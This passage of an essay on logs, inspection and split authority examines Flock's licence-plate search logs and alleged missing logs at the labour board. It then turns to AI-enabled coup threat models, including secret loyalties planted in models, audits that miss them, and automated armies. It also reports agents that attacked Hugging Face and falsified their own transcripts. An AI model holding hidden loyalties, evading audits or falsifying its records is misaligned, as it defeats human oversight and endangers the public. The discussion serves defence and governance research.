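Independent measurement worked well in the Volkswagen case because the researchers could obtain the cars without the company's permission and had a legal limit to compare their results with. It is harder to check whether an AI model behaves differently under test. The model may learn to recognise a test even if nobody at the company intends it to. To see its normal behaviour, an evaluator needs to look at real conversations, which belong to users who have a claim to privacy.

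### Flock's search logs

Flock Safety sells cameras that record the licence plate of every passing car. ACLU (2026) counts more than 120,000 Flock plate readers in the United States. According to Fortune (2026), thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share the data, so an officer in Texas can look for a car in Illinois.

Each search leaves an entry in a log, and in 2025 journalists and campaigners obtained many of these logs through public-records requests. They found local police searching on behalf of federal immigration officers, sometimes in states that restrict such help. In Texas, a sheriff's officer searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and wrote in the log's reason field that she had had an abortion. Without that field, the search would have looked like any other. The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety.

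Flock then changed what the logs disclose. In October 2025, it let police agencies remove the reason and case number from the search records they publish, according to a company announcement quoted by the campaign site Have I Been Flocked. In December, Flock told police customers that the logs of searches by other agencies would no longer include officers' names, the plates searched or descriptions of the vehicles, according to 404 Media. Flock had also replaced the free-text reason with a menu, as Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* points out. An officer choosing from a menu can't write something as revealing as the Texas entry.

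The same site says that Flock's software does not log a search if it rejects the stated reason, so an officer could try again with another reason. If that is right, a reviewer would see the accepted search but not the rejected attempt that would have made it suspicious.

Flock says it made the December change to protect officers and active investigations. The concern has some basis, because police had released unredacted logs, and a published plate could warn a suspect or expose an innocent driver. But 404 Media objects that Flock could have redacted plates from public copies instead of withholding them from police departments too. A department can still see the names and plates in its own officers' searches, according to Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*. It can't see which outside officer searched its cameras or for whom, and those searches had caused much of the controversy.

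Internal audits can still find abuse if someone reads a detailed log. In *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), the City of Mountain View, California, reports that its police department found through its own audit that federal agencies had accessed data from one of its cameras in 2024. News coverage and a records request about such access came during the audit, so it's unclear how much attention the finding would have received without them. In August 2026, a sheriff's office in Georgia arrested three former deputies accused of tracking people they knew personally. The sheriff credited Flock's new Audit Assistance tool with exposing them, according to Kantra's *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (2026).

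Flock announced the same week that all its police customers would have to adopt its accountability tools by the end of 2026, and that cities could block outside searches connected with immigration. The company attributes the changes to years of deliberation, but commercial pressure probably contributed. *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), by the digital-rights group EFF, reports that scores of towns had cancelled or suspended their contracts by then. EFF welcomes the shorter default period for keeping drivers' data, seven days instead of thirty, but still considers the reforms insufficient.

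The new tools should help a police chief catch misconduct the chief has no reason to tolerate, such as a deputy stalking a former partner. They are less useful if the chief approves of the contested searches, because the department decides what the public learns about them. An independent custodian could hold the full log and let an inspector or a judge examine names and plates without publishing them. This would meet Flock's concern about safety and still let someone outside the police ask who ran a search and why.

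### The labour board's missing logs

Daniel Berulis worked in the technology department of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that investigates unfair labour practices. In April 2025 he told Congress that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration unit then effectively led by Elon Musk, had arrived in March and demanded almost unlimited access to the NLRB's systems. By his account, described in *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (McLaughlin, 2025), when a colleague proposed creating DOGE's accounts in a way that would let the agency track their use, managers told the technical staff to stay out of DOGE's way.

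Berulis says he then saw about 10 gigabytes of data leave the network. The logs that should have recorded outgoing traffic were missing, somebody had switched off monitoring tools, and some actions could be traced only to a deleted account. The agency's case files include confidential testimony and the names of employees who want to form unions. Berulis didn't know who had deleted the logs or where the data went. Eleven technical experts reviewed his account for NPR, and internal documents supported parts of it, but none of this proves that DOGE took the files.

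An NLRB spokesman denied this, saying that DOGE had neither requested nor received access and that an internal investigation had found no breach. FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach* reported in May 2025 that the agency's inspector general had opened another investigation. That investigation was still open in July 2026.

Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no sign of DOGE activity in a later period. Its *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) covers 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally assigned to the agency. They had requested access to seven personnel systems but never collected their laptops, and the logs showed no sign-ins. Agency officials told the auditors that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, which contradicts Berulis's account. The auditors didn't examine March, to avoid overlapping with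 the inspector general, so their report neither confirms nor refutes Berulis's main allegation.

The agency had also deleted the DOGE staff's accounts on individual systems before the auditors asked to see them, so the auditors couldn't verify how much access those accounts had allowed. Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) says the deletion also eliminated the records of what DOGE had accessed and when. The audit office doesn't say that, and it was still able to check the sign-in logs of the main accounts.

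If another agency had kept a copy of the March traffic logs, investigators might have settled the matter within days. The copy would have cleared the people Berulis accuses if he is wrong. Without one, investigators have to weigh his screenshots against his agency's denial.

### Protection for employees who speak

Employees like Berulis and Roll can report things that no log contains, but they take a personal risk. Berulis's lawyer says somebody taped a threatening note to Berulis's door, with overhead photographs of him walking his dog. Wired reports that days after filing his complaint, Berulis had a minor accident and then found that his car's brakes had been cut. There is no public finding about who was responsible. Federal law forbids agencies to punish employees for such disclosures, but it can't protect them from anonymous threats.

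Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has barred AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific danger of catastrophe to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

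Senate Bill 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to see a falsified test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of suspected legal violations, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Senate Bill 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, so it would offer little help to someone dismissed for talking to METR, as Tomek Korbak says he was. The bill's protections are too new to have much of a record.

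The SEC gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2011. We can't know how many would have come forward without a reward, but it at least compensates them for what may be the end of a career. Senate Bill 53 offers whistleblowers no reward.

### How the evidence came out

In most of these cases, the evidence came from a person or a measurement that the organisation did not control.

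| Method | Tool defeated | How it came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firms' staff used private phones | Message archives | Requests for evidence in other investigations; firms reporting themselves | Nearly $3.6 billion in penalties |
| Google let chats delete themselves | Court discovery | Epic and other plaintiffs questioned the missing chats | Jurors could infer the worst; Epic won |
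| Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts unseen | Branch records and criminal trials | A former engineer, a group lawsuit and a public inquiry | Convictions quashed; over £1.2 billion in compensation |
| Uber locked computers during raids | Search warrants | Press sources and leaked documents | A second warrant in at least one case; no obstruction charge against Kalanick |
| Volkswagen's cars recognised the test | Emissions inspections | Independent road tests | $4.3 billion in US penalties; prison sentences |
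| Flock removed details from logs | Public and police review of searches | Notices to police customers; records requests | Cancelled contracts after wider criticism; new audit tools |
| Somebody removed logs at the labour board (alleged) | Access and traffic logs | An employee's disclosure | Denied by the agency; investigation open in July 2026 |

The table leaves out organisations whose resistance nobody has detected, so it can't show how often resistance succeeds. The missing cases probably also differ from the ones listed. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and test it, and Uber needed so many people to operate Ripley that some eventually talked about it. A company that needed only a few loyal employees, and whose system outsiders couldn't measure, would be much less likely to appear in the table.

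## Can these tools bind someone strong enough to ignore them?

Most of the schemes that came to light needed many people, and somebody talked. The hardest power holder to restrain would be one who needed hardly any help, kept the log, chose the inspector and could block the sanction. Few people have come close to that position, because even dictators depend on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors who might refuse an order.

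Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to AI more capable than humans. The paper mainly warns about heads of state, military officials and AI company leaders, in established democracies as well as dictatorships.

### Fewer people to persuade

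An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader, openly and perhaps legally. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. If nobody has settled whether the law or the leader's order comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused.

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while covertly working for someone else. Forethought considers company executives the greatest risk of this. An executive whose AI systems do the company's research could tell them to build the loyalty into their successors, which might later design weapons or run government offices.

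Even without such loyalties, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones best at hacking or weapons design. An executive could demand unmonitored use of such a model, citing security or productivity, and get strategic advice that no opponent could match.

Coup plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to shoot one another. The plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that they have already won, and count on everyone who disagrees to stay silent. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of an automated army would be enough if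 the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### How plausible is it?

The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and political strategy. The two kinds of loyalty matter most when governments and armies have also given such systems a great deal of work.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, objected that an executive who orders a secret loyalty should be afraid of it. A model that can hide one aim from the world might be hiding another from the company, and someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of handing power to a machine. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests private and never train the model to pass them. He conceded that the fear would still make some executives hesitate, because a plotter would have to get the model into the armed forces faster than rival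 companies could get theirs in.

Davidson has his own doubts about a coup by a company. The machines' loyalty to the company would have to survive tests that nobody has invented yet, and the company would have to hide or delete its training records. An army also uses hundreds of different systems, which contractors and military engineers check for flaws. A president would face fewer obstacles, since he could openly demand loyal machines and claim the legal authority to do so.

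Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he calls "very made up". He imagined two necessary steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which gives 16 per cent rather than 10, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because there is more than one route. The estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it is too rough for any finer comparison.

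Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation that a sophisticated secret loyalty would require, though they think models may develop these abilities soon. They wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents worked together and falsified some of their own transcripts. The agents weren't serving a plotter, but their conduct makes it harder to assume that models are too simple to conceal anything.

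### Which tool meets which danger

Forethought proposes a long list of safeguards, most of which are versions of logs, inspection and bounded authority.

| Danger | Logs | Inspection | Bounded authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | Record the leader's orders | Reveals whom the systems obey | Nobody commands enough systems alone; large orders need several approvals |
| Secret loyalty | Record who changed the training data, code or model | Searches the model and its training data for a hidden aim | Separate teams control separate stages of development |
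| Exclusive access | Record who used the strongest models, and for what | Tells outsiders what the models can do | Risky uses need several approvals; independent people get the same access |

Logs and inspection do least against an openly loyal workforce, because there is little to uncover. A president who announces that the robots will obey him has already told the public what an inspector would find. A court might rule against him, but the people it relies on to enforce the ruling would face his robots. Limits on command are more useful. Forethought suggests keeping the ordinary chain of command, so that a general can direct a large force only through human subordinates, or requiring several officials to approve large operations, possibly with a court veto. It also proposes a remote off-switch that follows fixed rules rather than the AI's own judgement.

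A log of what a system did won't reveal a secret loyalty if the system behaves normally until the decisive moment. It makes more sense to log the work of the people and programs that build the model, since somebody has to insert the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne therefore include tamper-proof logging among their defences, along with strict access controls and programmes to catch disloyal insiders.

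Forethought also recommends hashing a model's weights right after training and storing the hash in several safe places. Anyone with access to the weights can then check whether they have changed. The hash can't show that the model was honest when it was hashed, just as a Merkle tree can't show that its entries were true.

Davidson has since suggested that companies deposit a copy of each model's weights with a secure outside custodian. Auditors could examine the copy years later with methods that didn't exist when the company trained the model, and the company could no longer destroy the evidence. Filan pointed out that a company might deposit a different model from the one it uses. Comparing hashes would expose the switch, provided someone outside the company can confirm what its computers are running.

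Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. The blind auditing experiment supports this broad access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits mostly missed a loyalty planted in small test models, while inspection of the training data picked out planted examples. But an executive who chooses the auditor can also choose what the auditor sees. And if the company's private AI is far ahead of everyone else's, outsiders may not understand the methods they need to look for.

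Exclusive access is easier to log, because each use of the model is an event that can be recorded. Forethought proposes that reviewers compare the pattern of use with each person's duties, since a single request about a software flaw may be innocent. It would also require more people to approve projects that use a lot of computing power, and would give auditors, officials and legislators from every major party access to dangerous abilities, so that no group has them alone. All of these checks fail if the chief executive can get an unlogged account.

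Banerjee and Aarne call every defence they examine significantly underdeveloped, including audits of training data and finished models. They don't expect market incentives to fix this, and they recommend that American intelligence agencies test AI companies' security by attacking it.

### When nobody can impose the sanction

Deterrence requires the expected sanction to exceed the gain from abuse. Suppose inspection and detection are both certain, the sanction is 200 and the gain is 10. The chance that detection leads to a sanction must then be above 5 per cent. If the power holder has captured the courts and that chance is 1 per cent, the expected sanction is 2. More inspectors can't raise it, because detection is already certain.

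An attempt to seize power changes the calculation further. If it succeeds, nobody is left to punish the plotter, and if it fails, the plotter gains nothing. Let f be the chance of failure. The attempt is unattractive only when

f × s > (1 − f) × g

With a sanction s of 200 and a gain g of 1,000, the chance of failure f must exceed 83 per cent to deter an attempt. Doubling the sanction lowers that threshold only to 71 per cent. A harsher punishment therefore achieves less than making the attempt likely to fail, and bounded authority is the main way to do that.

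Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. One is that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent. A government, for example, can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. But a supplier's refusal protects little if the customer can easily go elsewhere, as the Department of War did when Anthropic kept its terms.

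An executive can abolish a log in the name of productivity if it slows researchers down. If it barely affects their work, the executive has no innocent excuse for abolishing it, and everyone else can take its removal as a warning. This is a good reason to make safeguards easy to work with before anyone wants to remove them.

Forethought also expects many would-be plotters to be opportunists, who might take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards first. The hospital employees who stopped opening a patient's file after one email were also opportunists, though their misconduct was far less serious. Finally, nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to agree on limits now. That argument is weaker for the few who already have good reason to think they will be in that position.

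### Five custodians

Splitting control can make an attempt fail even if some of the people involved are willing to help. Suppose that a system carries out a dangerous order only if three of five custodians approve it. Each has a 20 per cent chance of being corruptible, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are corruptible is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

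or about 5.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single custodian. The 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four.

Requiring more approvals makes abuse less likely but makes it easier to block a legitimate order. The last column of the table assumes each custodian has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing.

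| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that enough custodians are corruptible | Chance that a legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

If only one approval is needed, five custodians are much more dangerous than one, because a plotter can try each of them in turn. Requiring all five to approve nearly eliminates the risk of corruption, but two in five legitimate orders then fail. Three or four approvals are a reasonable compromise for an order to attack. For an emergency shutdown, where delay may be the greater danger, requiring fewer might be better.

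The benefit depends on the custodians being independent. If all five answer to one employer who can dismiss them, and that employer has a 20 per cent chance of being corruptible, the risk can return to 20 per cent. If the employer could make them act together in half of all cases, and they decided independently in the rest, the risk would be about 13 per cent. Splitting control can even increase the risk where corruption is the norm. If each custodian has a 60 per cent chance of being corruptible, the chance that at least three are corruptible is 68 per cent. A leader who has already purged the civil service therefore gives up little control by setting up a committee.

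Custodians should therefore have different employers, and different people should appoint them. The same principle applies to machines. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while a rival company's AI has the power to shut it down, and that the two companies could audit each other's models for secret loyalties. But buying from several weapons manufacturers doesn't guarantee independence. Forethought warns that if they all use the same AI to design their weapons, it could compromise all their products.

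### Seeing a system and controlling it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) challenges the assumption that someone who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency and find it inadequate for governing algorithmic systems.

Anyone can read the yearly notices that US presidents issue to continue national emergencies, or the bias audits that some New York employers publish. More detailed disclosures would not restrain the presidents or the employers, because readers have no power to stop what the documents describe.

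Logs and inspection can't by themselves bind someone strong enough to ignore them, but they can help others resist that person. In Singh's account of coups, a majority can oppose a coup and still lose because each opponent thinks the others have given in. With a public record, thousands of officials could learn at the same moment that an order was illegal and that their colleagues know it too. A confidential report to a company's board can't have that effect. To resist, the officials must also have something to withhold, such as their labour, their money or one of the approvals an order requires.

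### Who checks the inspectors?

Every safeguard gives somebody new power. An inspector learns secrets that a rival or a foreign government would pay for. Whoever holds the off-switch for an army's robots could leave the country defenceless during an invasion, or could help a coup by disabling only the units that would resist it.

AI systems that obey the law would also give power to whoever interprets it for them. Forethought considers training AI to follow the judgments of a special committee, and warns that the committee could then stage its own coup. If a supreme court claimed the powers of the president and the legislature today, the army would probably ignore it, but an AI army trained to defer to the court would obey.

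Filan worried that machines might follow the law too strictly, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson conceded that even a carefully written rule might lock in too much, and suggested training AI to predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Filan replied that good faith is hard to define.

Appointing someone to inspect the inspectors leaves the problem of who inspects that person. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, prefer an arrangement that the criminologist John Braithwaite described as "many semi-autonomous powers recursively checking one another". Each power is independent enough to do its job, but not so independent that it escapes scrutiny. In one of their examples, a drug company's quality manager rejects a batch and the production manager wants to overrule the decision,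 which requires the chief executive's approval. The company can still release the batch, but a named person is responsible for releasing it.

OpenAI's crisis in late 2023 shows how hard it is to bind a powerful executive. The company's non-profit board, which was supposed to protect its public mission, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. After investors objected and employees threatened to resign, Altman returned and most of the board left. Cohen and Suzor observe that the board never gave those groups clear and persuasive reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary. In holding the board to account, employees and investors also removed a check on Altman. Anyone who uses a power to stop a company or a weapon should have to explain why immediately.

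Companies can also get rid of the people who check them. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner, and Google scrapped an AI ethics board after employees protested against some of its members. Cohen and Suzor recommend protecting such people from arbitrary dismissal, for example by legally requiring companies to fill their posts, or by having shareholders or an independent committee appoint them. They also want rules against conflicts of interest, like those that stop accounting firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

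Secure tenure protects bad inspectors along with good ones, so it should come with narrow powers. An inspector can have the right to read a model's weights but not to alter them. The holders of an off-switch can have the power to stop a system but not to direct it, and every use can go into a log they don't control. Davidson similarly encourages employees to blow the whistle, but opposes secretly altering a training run to block a suspected loyalty, because that is so similar to inserting one.

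### What remains outside the leader's control

Courts are a stronger check on companies than on governments. A judge who orders an AI company to hand over documents can rely on officials who don't work for the company, while a ruling against a president depends on the president's own officials complying. Courts could lose this advantage over a company that had its own army. Even a successful case can take months, as Anthropic's did in California, which would be far too slow to stop a coup.

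Rival suppliers are useful against secret loyalties, because a competitor has the skill to find one and a commercial reason to expose it. They are less reliable when a supplier refuses a government's demands, because a competitor can profit by accepting them. A law that set the same minimum limits for all suppliers could keep them from undercutting one another.

Investors can restrain an executive if they have the votes. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick held shares with extra voting power for eight years and controlled three board seats. The board diluted his control in 2017, after a long series of scandals, according to Cohen and Suzor. But investors mainly protect the value of their investment, and at OpenAI they backed the executive whom the board had tried to remove.

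Staff who refuse to cooperate have historically been the most important check. Davidson describes American soldiers as strongly loyal to the Constitution and says that Trump met resistance when he wanted military help against protests. He would like employees of AI companies to decide in advance what would make them speak out, and whistleblower laws give some of them a little protection for doing so. The threat to resign worked at OpenAI because the company couldn't function without its staff, but that threat weakens as AI takes over more of the work. Forethought therefore wants different human teams to keep control of different stages of AI development, even when machines could do all of it. This would slow a company down, so it may last only if competitors have to do the same.

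Foreign states can withhold chips, models or trade. They can also share control by treaty, as the United States and Britain did in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which each promised not to use atomic weapons against third countries without the other's consent. Davidson thinks refusing to sell powerful AI to autocracies would only delay them, because China could eventually supply it. Foreign governments also have their own interests, and a leader can dismiss their inspectors as spies. These governments would have the least leverage over whichever country leads in AI. Forethought fears that a successful coup there could give the plotters effective control over the rest of the world.
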